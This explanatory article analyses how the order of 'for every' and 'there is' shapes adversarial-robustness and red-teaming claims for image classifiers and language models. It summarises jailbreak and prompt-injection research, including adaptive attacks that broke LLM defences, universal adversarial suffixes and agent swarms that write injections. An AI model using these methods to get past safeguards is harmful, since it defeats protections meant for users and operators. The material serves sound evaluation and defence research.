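# Order of quantifiers in adversarial robustness guarantees and red-teaming results

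## What "for every" and "there is" mean in a robustness claim

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep behaving as intended while someone tries to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in spam filters and image recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the earliest known attacks to 1988. In 2013 two groups of researchers independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks, and the same questions now arise for chatbots and for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Evidence of robustness can be a mathematical proof about a network, a benchmark score, or a report by testers who tried to break a product. Each is a claim about a range of attacks and a range of inputs, so each contains "for every" and "there is", explicitly or implicitly, and changing their order can turn a modest claim into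 a very strong one.

### Quantifiers and dependence

Logicians call "for every" the universal quantifier (∀) and "there is", meaning "there is at least one", the existential quantifier (∃).

Take a building with a hundred locked doors. "For every lock there is a key" is true of any ordinary building, where the caretaker carries a large ring with a separate key for each door. "There is a key for every lock", if it means that one key opens all hundred doors, is true only where somebody has cut a master key. English allows that sentence either meaning. The symbols do not:

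∀ lock ∃ key: the key opens the lock (a full ring)

∃ key ∀ lock: the key opens the lock (a master key)

A building with a master key satisfies both lines, because that key opens every door. A building with a full ring of keys but no master key satisfies only the upper line. *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers*, a University of Washington teaching note, gives the general rule that an ∃∀ sentence implies its ∀∃ counterpart, but not vice versa. Swapping two quantifiers of the same kind doesn't change the meaning.

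Bajnok and Francis (2021), in *Secrets and Quantifiers*, use locks and keys to explain a small game in which the order of the quantifiers matters. One player holds a secret list s of four positive whole numbers. The other submits a list q of the same kind and is told the sum q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃ + q₄s₄. The question q opens the secret s if no other secret would have given the same answer. Every secret has some question that opens it, but no single question opens every secret, because for any q the secrets (1, 1, 1+q₄, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1+q₃) give the same sum. The question (1, 5, 10, 20) opens the secret (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, because every other secret gives a sum larger than 36. For an arbitrary secret, Bajnok and Francis pick four numbers, no two of which share a factor, each larger than the matching entry of the secret, and build the question by multiplying them together three at a time.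 This method requires knowing the secret, so although a question that opens it exists, the questioner does not know which one it is.

What separates the two orders is dependence. In ∀x∃y the choice of y comes after x and may change with it, while in ∃y∀x a single y has to serve for all x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) gives the exact version. The sentence ∀x∃y R(x, y) is true when there is a function g, which logicians call a Skolem function, such that R(x, g(x)) holds for every x. In other words,

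∀x ∃y R(x, y) amounts to ∃g ∀x R(x, g(x)).

In the caretaker example, g is the set of labels on the key ring, which assigns a key to each door. In the master-key sentence, g is constant because it assigns the same key to every door.

In claims with several quantifiers, the order must show which facts each choice can depend on. Suppose an attacker can see an image x but not the result r of a coin toss that a defence makes while processing it. Writing ∀x ∀r ∃a would let the attack a depend on both x and r. The right form is ∀x ∃a ∀r, in which a can depend on x but must work whether the coin lands heads or tails.

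Denying a quantified sentence also follows a fixed rule. Every ∀ becomes ∃, every ∃ becomes ∀, the order stays the same, and the statement after the quantifiers is negated. The denial of "there is a key that opens every lock" is "for every key there is a lock that it does not open". This denial can be true even if every lock has a key that opens it.

### The terms of attack and defence

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate, usually small, change to an input that makes the classifier get it wrong. The standard illustration is a pair of photographs. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin show a peacock that a neural network labels correctly and a copy, with changes the eye cannot detect, that the network labels a scorpion.

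A change is commonly counted as "small" if no pixel changes by more than some amount ε (epsilon). The network is then robust at one photograph if it gives the right label to every version of that photograph within ε. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) writes this condition with an explicit ∀ over all such versions. Robust accuracy extends the idea from one photograph to a test set. It is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change to each.

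A language model writes text in reply to a prompt and has no fixed list of categories. Its developer decides which tasks it should refuse, trains it to refuse them, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors how people use the product. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes developers combining such safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. Attacking the model is therefore different from attacking the product, because a filter may still block a prompt that gets past the model's training.

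A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The person typing is normally the attacker. In a prompt injection the attacker plants text in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, in order to turn it against its user. (NIST's glossary is wider and also counts a direct form, in which the user types the injected text.)

The threat model is the stated set of attacks that a defence is supposed to withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define it by assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They treat it as part of the defence because a robustness claim without one is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker who is free to replace the peacock with a photograph of a scorpion will always change the label.

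Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs that play the attacker. Studies often report the result as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate is usually the share of goals the attacker reached, though its name suggests a share of attacks, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

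### Six variables

Six things can vary in a robustness claim, and a complete claim settles all of them.

| Symbol | Stands for | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | the defence | the network and any processing around it | the model with its filters, monitors and rules |
| x or q | the input or request | a photograph x with correct label y | a harmful task q that the system should refuse |
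| a | the attack | a change to the pixels | a prompt, a conversation or a planted text |
| A | the attack class | all changes of at most ε per pixel | for example, all texts up to some length |
| r | the defender's randomness | noise that the defence adds to the photograph | the random draws behind each word of the reply |
| k | the attacker's budget | queries to the classifier | attempts, or hours of work |

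B(f, q, a, r) means that attack a makes system f comply with request q when the random draws are r. For a classifier, a photograph x replaces q, and B(f, x, a, r) means that f gives the wrong label to x after attack a has altered it.

The attack class need not be the same for every input. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, defines it as a rule that assigns each input its own set of permitted changes, which suits a set such as "everything close to this photograph". Randomness matters most for language models because they usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. For the budget, *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) describes the attacker's access to a classifier as an oracle that answers queries and tracks how many are left.

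B leaves implicit who decides whether a reply counts as a success and whether a may depend on f. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion for success from the human or automatic judge that stands in for it and makes mistakes. If the attacker chooses a after studying f, the attack is adaptive and a may depend on f; if the attack was prepared beforehand, it may not.

Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) sorts security questions about networks by their quantifiers. Whether one hidden trigger forces the same label on all inputs is an ∃∀ question, and whether every input has some small change that fools the network is a ∀∃ question.

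### Three ordinary sentences

"The model is robust." In its strongest reading this is

∀q ∀a∈A ∀r: not B(f, q, a, r).

All the quantifiers are of one kind, so their order makes no difference. The claim already covers an attack designed next year with full knowledge of f, provided the attack lies in A. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it requires showing that no attack gets through. The ordinary sentence leaves out A, and with it most of the claim's content. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes up to size 1.5 on one measure of distance. An attack that is small on a different measure may be a useful discovery, but it does not refute that claim. The ordinary sentence also leaves out whether f is the bare model or the whole product, and whether "every q" is meant literally. Usually it is not, and the claim covers a share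 of a test set instead.

"The model was jailbroken." This needs only

∃q ∃a∈A ∃r: B(f, q, a, r).

A claim that a model can be jailbroken is true if one prompt succeeds on one request in one random draw. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red-teaming is meant as this kind of existence proof and doesn't try to measure how common the failure is. Readers may easily assume the claim means more. It leaves open whether the same prompt works for every request in some class, which would make it a universal attack (∃a ∀q), and whether every request has a prompt that works for it (∀q ∃a). It also leaves open whether the prompt works on every random draw or worked once in a thousand tries, what the budget was, and which safeguards were switched on.

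"No jailbreak was found." Let T be the list of attempts that the testers actually made, each a request, a prompt and the random draws that happened to come up, with at most k entries. The sentence then means

∀(q, a, r)∈T: not B(f, q, a, r).

It looks like the formula for robustness, but T is a finite list and A is normally far too large to search. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Clever attackers do much better than random trials, but they can still miss failures. The same difficulty affects measured robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the measured figure as an upper bound on the true one, since an undiscovered, stronger attack could lower it. To judge how much evidence a failed search provides,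 a reader would have to know how the testers chose T, how large k was, what they knew about f and what they were looking for.

### Three requests and three prompts

Suppose a system should refuse three requests, testers have three prompts, and chance plays no part.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | opens | opens | fails |
| q₂ | opens | fails | fails |
| q₃ | fails | fails | opens |

Every row contains an "opens", so some prompt works for every request, which means ∀q ∃a is true. No column is all "opens", so no single prompt works for every request, and ∃a ∀q is false. Prompt a₁ fails on q₃, a₂ fails on q₂ and q₃, and a₃ fails on q₁ and q₂. Testers who looked for a universal jailbreak among these prompts could truthfully report finding none, even though an attacker could get any of the three tasks done.

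On the function reading, that attacker follows a function g that sends q₁ and q₂ to a₁, and q₃ to a₃, so g(q) works on q for every request. An attacker who does not know g can try a₁ and, if it fails, a₃, so two attempts are enough for any request. One attack procedure therefore defeats the system on every request even though no single prompt does, which is why it helps to reserve "attack" for the prompt and call the method that picks prompts an "attack procedure".

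The table also gives three different attack success rates, depending on how successes are counted. If an attack on a request succeeds when any prompt works, the rate is three out of three, or 100%. If the testers must use one prompt for all requests, their best choice is a₁, and the rate is two out of three, about 67%. The first rate comes from picking the best prompt for each request and then averaging over requests, while the second comes from averaging over requests for each prompt and then picking the best prompt. This is the difference between ∀∃ and ∃∀, with an average in place of "for every". Counting each attempt separately gives four successes out of nine, or 44%.

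## Attacks chosen before or after the defence is known

When testers report that they found no jailbreak, it matters whether they tried fixed attacks, such as prompts from a public collection older than the system, or adaptive ones. Many systems that do very well on fixed attacks have failed against nearly every adaptive one.

### Three claims

Keep the request and the random draws constant, and write B(f, a) when attack a gets past defence f. Let L be a list of attacks that somebody drew up before f existed, A the attack class in the threat model, and F a set of defences useful enough to deploy. (Without that restriction, a system that refuses everything would count as a perfect defence.)

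| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| f resists a list of attacks fixed in advance | ∀a∈L: not B(f, a) |
| f resists every attack in the threat model | ∀a∈A: not B(f, a) |
| one attack defeats every defence | ∃a∈A ∀f∈F: B(f, a) |

A defence that resists every attack in A also resists any list L drawn from A, but a defence that resists L may not resist the rest of A. A developer who has the list can block each string on it, so for every finite list there is a defence that resists it (∀L ∃f). A buyer would want a single defence that resists every list (∃f ∀L), which is a much stronger guarantee.

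If a single attack in A defeats every defence in F, then no defence in F resists all of A. The converse does not hold, because researchers might break every defence in F but need a different attack for each.

These formulas do not include the attacker's knowledge. A prompt that gets past f does so whether or not its author knew anything about f. That knowledge does affect whether anyone finds the prompt, so adaptive testing is a better way to search for counterexamples to the claim about A.

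### A string or a procedure

Suppose a model complies with any harmful request that reaches it, and its developer can put one of two filters in front of it. Filter f₁ blocks every prompt that contains a digit, and f₂ blocks every prompt that does not. Every prompt gets past exactly one of them, so no string defeats both. But an attacker who learns which filter is running can delete the digits to get past f₁ or add one to get past f₂. This procedure M takes the defence as input and, for either filter, returns a string that defeats it.

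The rule about Skolem functions covers the general case:

∀f∈F ∃a∈A B(f, a) amounts to ∃M ∀f∈F B(f, M(f)).

Suppose every defence in F has some attack that beats it. Then "there is an attack that defeats every defence" is true if "attack" means M, the function that maps each defence to an attack that beats it, but may be false if "attack" means a single string. A report has to specify which meaning is intended. The equivalence guarantees only that M exists as a function, and M may not be practical to carry out.

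The distinction is explicit in *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write attack algorithms, where each method takes a model and a target output and returns a string. In *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, the testers optimised a separate text against each defence they compared and replayed it only against that one. Such a comparison holds the method M constant and lets the attack text a vary. *RATION* (2026), on another agent defence, could not make that comparison because its adaptive attacks targeted only the new defence. It warns that its figures for rival defences may understate how vulnerable they are.

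An attack procedure can also be fixed before the defence is known. The standard attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the network's error. They compute a new perturbation for every network, so the perturbation depends on f, but researchers designed the algorithms with earlier networks in mind. Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing algorithms at their default settings is not enough, because researchers have tuned them only against existing defences. A new defence can pass such a test by preventing the algorithm from finding damaging perturbations that still exist.

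### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule that dates back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. The defender may keep a small secret, like the key to a cipher, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

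Cryptographers build this assumption into their definitions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the usual form, which covers all possible attackers that satisfy some computational assumption. A common choice is all attackers that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In outline:

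for every efficient M, the chance that M(f) succeeds, over the random choice of the key, is negligible.

The quantifier ranges over procedures because a claim about all strings would be false, since the key is a string that opens the cipher. The attack procedure M may depend on everything about the cipher f except the key. Few defences of neural networks come with a proof of this kind, so researchers mostly try to build an M against a particular defence and report how far they succeeded.

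### Broken image defences, 2018 and 2020

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them relied on disrupting the gradient. Some included a step that blocks the gradient, others randomised the input, and others chained so many computations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large.

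Athalye and colleagues developed an attack method for each case. When a step had no gradient, they ran the real step forwards but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. When the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. When the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem in other variables. Their attacks stayed within each paper's own threat model and cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh.

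The share of new defences that came with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, most of which had such an evaluation, without needing new techniques. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed.

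Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If M is an algorithm, their result has the form ∀f ∃M, with the algorithm chosen after the defence. A group of experts succeeded every time by reading each paper and its code, guessing why the defence might fail, and testing the guess. This could also be called a procedure, but not one that another laboratory could run as a program.

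### Twelve language-model defences, 2025

According to Nasr and colleagues, language model researchers had largely forgotten this by 2025. They tested defences on stored collections of old jailbreaks, or ran a generic optimiser with little compute. Nasr's team attacked twelve defences with four families of methods, all of which repeatedly propose attacks, score them, keep the best and adjust. Gradient methods estimate which changes of wording will help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on the scores of its own attacks. Search methods keep a population of prompts and use a language model to mutate them. Human attacks, the fourth family, came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

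For each defence, the team picked the method it expected to work best, so it chose both the method and the string after seeing f.

| Approach | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% success each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | success in every case tested |
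| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | success in every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the ready-made injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking software, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the team used each original paper's test set-up and these differ.

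The results on MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. Without a description of this check, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time by keeping what worked. With the description, it found injections that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%. Most of its success therefore came from feedback. An attacker who can query f repeatedly and see the outcome is already adapting to it, even without knowing its design.

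On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The human figure counts a scenario if any participant succeeded in it, so it does not show that any one participant succeeded in all of them.

### AI agents as attackers

Some adaptive attacks can be automated, despite the earlier claim that they could not be. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published image defences by themselves, and *Claudini* reports that the best agents had a success rate of 21% on real defences and 75% on ones written as exercises.

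In *Claudini*, agents received more than 30 published attack algorithms and a scoring script, and had to write better algorithms. They developed these on three small models, which they tried to force to output random sequences of words. The best algorithms were then used to attack the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which none of the agents had worked on. The attacks succeeded on all 50 test instructions, against 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. The algorithms were therefore fixed before the defence was known, and the attack strings were chosen afterwards. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and the method requires access to the model's weights. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should have to survive such automated research before anyone believes its robustness claims.

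Weaker access can also be enough for an attacker to adapt to a defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write injections against ten defences. The model received only the success or failure of earlier attempts, not the identity of the defence, and had six rounds for each target. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by the filter PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% with AgentDojo's standard injection to 28% with the model's injections. With the filter DataFilter, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

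When Ma and colleagues also gave the attacker the reason for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28% to 23.4%. The attacker had concentrated on getting past the filter and produced text that the agent then ignored. Extra information can make a particular attack procedure less successful, although it would never hurt an ideal attacker, which could disregard it.

PIGuard now has three published success rates: 0%, 28% and 71%. The last two come from different set-ups, so the gap between them is not due only to the different attackers. All three rates are hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced them.

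Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe the largest automated effort in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They ran sixteen agents in eight teams, which shared notes and a budget of up to 320 queries for each of 100 scenarios. Each attack aimed to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's task. The call was usually harmless, so that a model could not pass merely by recognising dangerous requests. Fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a large public red-teaming competition succeed against recent Gemini models. When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and defender, it resisted the swarm in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after the full budget. Three leading open-weight models resisted in 1%.

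These scenarios differ from the competition's, and the Gemini models ran without their external filters, so f here is the model alone. Comparing the attackers is more instructive. Two older Gemini models, running the same swarm, never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, so testing with only those two attackers would have produced two adaptive evaluations with perfect scores.

### Defences that have held

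Adversarial training was the notable survivor among the 2018 image defences. It computes new damaging perturbations during training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on a standard set of small photographs to 47%, which did not contradict its developers' claims. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

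For agents, the best results come from restricting what the system may do. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of data came from and stop untrusted text from supplying, for example, the account number for a payment. If the rules are right, rewording the injection does not help the attacker. This gives a reason to believe that the defence holds for every wording, which testing a sample of wordings could not provide. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks on CaMeL succeeded in at most 1.8% of cases on any of five models, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 26% of its ordinary tasks under CaMeL, compared with 67% without it. With ROPE, the same model completed 60% of its tasks and 4.4% of attacks succeeded, though Ma and three of the same colleagues also designed ROPE. Six rounds is also a light test, and Nasr and colleagues included no defence of this type among their twelve.

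*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On its newly written test cases, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against CaMeL and 17.5% of the time with no defence. On the older cases, no attack succeeded against any configuration, including the undefended one, because the underlying model was recent enough to resist them. Those cases therefore could not show whether CaMeL added any protection.

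In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a defence that used ordinary program code to check the model's replies leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

### The dispute over Sabre

Researchers have used "adaptive" to mean different things. Sabre, a defence that Diallo and Patras presented at a major security conference in 2024, cleans an image before classifying it. Their paper described it as virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0% by changing one line of the test code.

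That line applied the smooth stand-in that the 2018 work had used to break defences. Sabre's cleaning step already had a usable gradient, so replacing it with the stand-in weakened the attack. Sabre's developers released three further versions. Carlini countered the first by putting the stand-in back, the second by switching off a rounding step during the attack, and the third by reversing the direction of the attack's steps. Only the first of these versions kept any real resistance, and only on images of handwritten digits. There, turning every pixel black or white held the attack to 21%, but simple rounding of that kind was already known to do better without Sabre.

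The developers replied that by "adaptive attacks" they meant attacks that pick the most suitable method for each image, possibly from several. They wrote that designing an attack specifically against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. Carlini answered that the term already had a standard meaning, that the paper did not state a different one, and that an attack can be adaptive only to a particular defence.

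The developers' reading does describe a real test. With algorithms M₁ to M₅ it amounts to

∀x ∀i≤5: not B(f, x, Mᵢ(f, x)),

which is harder to pass than any one of the five alone, and in which every perturbation depends on both the network and the image. But all five algorithms are older than Sabre. The claim is still about a fixed list, only now the list contains procedures instead of strings, and the developer can fit the defence to it in the same way. Carlini has the better of the argument, because a reader of the original paper would have taken it to promise more.

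A similar mistake arose over Sabre, whose reported accuracy stayed near 93% when the attacker could change each pixel by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn any photograph solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. The developers accepted the theoretical point but replied that an attack method isn't guaranteed to find such changes. Their reply supports only the claim that the methods they tried found no attack, but the disputed figure was supposed to measure robustness.

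### A defence that claims less

Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, avoid the problem by specifying which attacker they tested against. Their defence inserts punctuation into a prompt at positions chosen by an evolutionary search, which disrupts many jailbreaks but leaves ordinary questions readable. They distinguish attackers who do not know a defence is present, attackers who know its type, and attackers who know the exact rule. They test only the first kind and do not claim that the defence works against the third.

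Across 33 models and 22 kinds of jailbreak, the share of replies that a judge model scored 8 or more out of 10 for compliance fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. The average score for answers to harmless questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35.

Carlini and colleagues would see little value in this, since they think nothing justifies studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. That seems too strict for a product that faces many unskilled attackers. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attempts and belong in a larger defence.

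A company might claim more by keeping the rule secret, but Kerckhoffs's principle would require the rule to be easy to replace if it leaked. The published search took about 1.2 million calls to the target model, running for 105 generations of 50 candidate rules on 230 prompts, and the paper prints the rule it found. One of the jailbreaks that best resisted the defence was also an optimisation method, the kind an attacker could most easily rerun against the defended system.

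### How much computing power to grant the attacker

A more practical complaint is that the strongest tests assume an attacker that no defence will face in practice. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker large computing resources and, in some tests, access to the defence's internal scores. Ma and colleagues say that such results show whether a defence can be broken in principle, but are hard to repeat because they involve human help. They prefer an attack that needs few resources and that anyone can rerun.

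Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not to measure the resources needed to break it. They accept that security can depend on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography. But a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day does not provide that difficulty.

The 2026 results also weaken the complaint, because six rounds, or a few hundred queries, have been enough to break several defences that scored well on fixed attacks. But if a benchmark reruns a short attack using a frozen procedure, developers can tune against that procedure, as they did with lists of strings. Ma and colleagues answer that their attacker would run again on the improved filter. That is true, but it would use the same strategies and the same six rounds.

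The complaint is reasonable where a defence slows attackers down. In one comparison, Kurakin and colleagues left an older Gemini model's external protections on and allowed 25 queries per scenario, and their attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios. A claim limited to attackers with 25 queries is legitimate, and it may be the relevant one for a service that bans suspicious accounts. The claim needs to state the query limit, because Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell by 21 percentage points between 150 and 320 queries.

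## One attack for each input or one attack for all

An attacker who has studied a defence may still have to choose one attack before seeing the inputs. Someone who sticks a patterned film over a camera lens cannot change the pattern for each scene, but someone who uploads altered photographs can compute a different alteration for each one. An image classifier may perform fairly well with any single film and still fail on every altered photograph.

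Hold the defence f constant and leave chance aside. The two weaknesses are then

∀x ∃a∈A: B(f, x, a) (per-input vulnerability: every input has an attack that works on it)

∃a∈A ∀x: B(f, x, a) (universal vulnerability: one attack works on every input)

Per-input vulnerability corresponds to the caretaker's full key ring and universal vulnerability to the master key. Measured results seldom reach "every input", so researchers report shares. Let B equal 1 when the attack works and 0 when it does not:

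per-input rate = average over x of [max over a of B(f, x, a)]

universal rate = max over a of [average over x of B(f, x, a)]

In the table of three requests and three prompts, the per-input rate was 100% and the universal rate was about 67%. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the per-input rate.

### The inequality between the two rates

The universal rate never exceeds the per-input rate, and the proof takes two lines:

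1. For any attack a and input x, B(f, x, a) ≤ max over a′ of B(f, x, a′), since a is one of the attacks in the maximum.
2. Averaging both sides over x shows that no attack's average exceeds the per-input rate, and the universal rate is the best attack's average.

Suppose ten inputs are split into five pairs, and each of five perturbations fools only its own pair. Every input has a perturbation that fools it, so the per-input rate is 100% and robust accuracy is zero. But each perturbation fools two of the ten inputs, so the universal rate is 20%. A developer could truthfully report that no single perturbation reduces accuracy below 80%.

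This is the widest gap that five perturbations can produce. An attacker who chooses among m attacks for each input has a success rate of at most m times the universal rate, because each attack adds at most the universal rate to the total. The two rates are equal when one of the attacks works on every input that any of the others works on.

### Taking the best attack on each image

Athalye and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to run many attacks and report "the mean over the best attack per image". Suppose one attack fools the model on 30 images out of 100 and another fools it on a different 30. Reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 70%, even though the testers have found perturbations that fool the model on 60 images. Taking the best attack on each image gives 40%, which is closer to what robust accuracy is meant to measure. Under this rule, adding an attack can lower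 the reported accuracy but never raise it.

The algorithms in this example compute a new perturbation for every image, so the 30% is not the rate of one universal perturbation. The inequality still applies, because its proof works for any collection of attacks, including procedures. In the study of twelve defences, the human participants' collective success rate was a per-input rate of this kind.

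### The same quantities for language models

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis, defines both quantities for text. The per-input version is the highest chance of success among all rewordings within a set distance of a request, averaged over the test requests. The distance may count changed words or measure a change in meaning. The universal version defines an attack's risk as its average success over inputs multiplied by a severity score, and robustness as one minus the highest risk of any single attack. If severity is always 1, robustness is one minus the universal rate.

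The thesis also defines a "global vulnerability index", which averages over attacks as well as inputs, so it generally differs from both the per-input and universal rates. In the ten-input example, the index is 20% if all five perturbations have equal weight. Adding five perturbations that never succeed to the test set would halve it to 10% without changing either rate. Such an index describes a particular mix of attacks and is of little use for assessing an attacker who can choose among them.

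Maloyan treats an attack as a function that turns one input into another, so a single attack may be a procedure that searches for the worst rewording of each request. The index for that procedure alone equals the per-input measure. A claim about universal attacks therefore needs a limit on how the attack may vary with the input, such as requiring it to add the same pixel values to every image or append the same text to every request.

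### Universal perturbations of images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single perturbation can change an image classifier's label on most natural images. They call a perturbation of limited size universal if it changes the label on at least a chosen share of natural images, not necessarily all of them.

Their algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation does not fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it, and trims the total back to the size limit. It repeats this until the perturbation fools the classifier on enough of the images.

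They built each perturbation from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others. No pixel could change by more than 10 on a scale of 255, a limit that *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes as a popular choice. On each of the six networks they attacked, a single perturbation changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the test images. By the inequality, perturbations chosen separately for each image within the same limit could change the labels of at least as many. Even a perturbation built from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, changed one network's labels for more than 30% of the test images.

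The classifier gave most of the perturbed images one of a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so the same perturbation moves many different images into those regions.

Further training helped only a little. After the most vulnerable network was trained on data in which about half the images carried one of ten known universal perturbations, a new perturbation computed for it still fooled 76.2% of the test images, down from 93.7%. Blocking known perturbations is not promising either, since running the algorithm on the same images in a different order produced quite different perturbations.

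### Universal suffixes for language models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They left the user's harmful request unchanged and searched for a suffix to append to it that would make the model begin its reply by agreeing. A single search covered many requests and several open models, starting with one request and adding another whenever the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The aim was an ∃a ∀q attack, one suffix that would work on every request.

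The search used the weights of Vicuna, an open model, and obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from it. The prompts also worked on commercial models that could only be queried, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. These rates are reported for "the prompts" in the plural, so they may not be the universal rate of any single suffix. If a request counts as broken when any of several suffixes works, the result lies between the universal rate and the per-input rate.

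Success rates also depend on how replies are scored. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows the scoring of Zou's team, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal". A rambling, useless reply could therefore count as a success, and a harmful reply would count as a refusal if it contained the word "illegal". These rates measure how often the model failed to refuse, which is only loosely related to how much help the attacker got.

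Since 2023, developers have surrounded their models with filters and monitors, and products now differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with attacks that recombined known jailbreak techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

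### Certifying against a shared perturbation

A per-input certificate is a proof that one particular image keeps its correct label under every allowed perturbation. A certificate against universal perturbations sets a floor under accuracy: whichever single perturbation δ the attacker adds to all the images, the network still classifies at least a share p of them correctly. Let S stand for a set that contains a share p of the images. The two guarantees are

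∃S ∀δ ∀x∈S: f classifies x + δ correctly (per-input certificates for a share p)

∀δ ∃S ∀x∈S: f classifies x + δ correctly (a universal certificate at level p)

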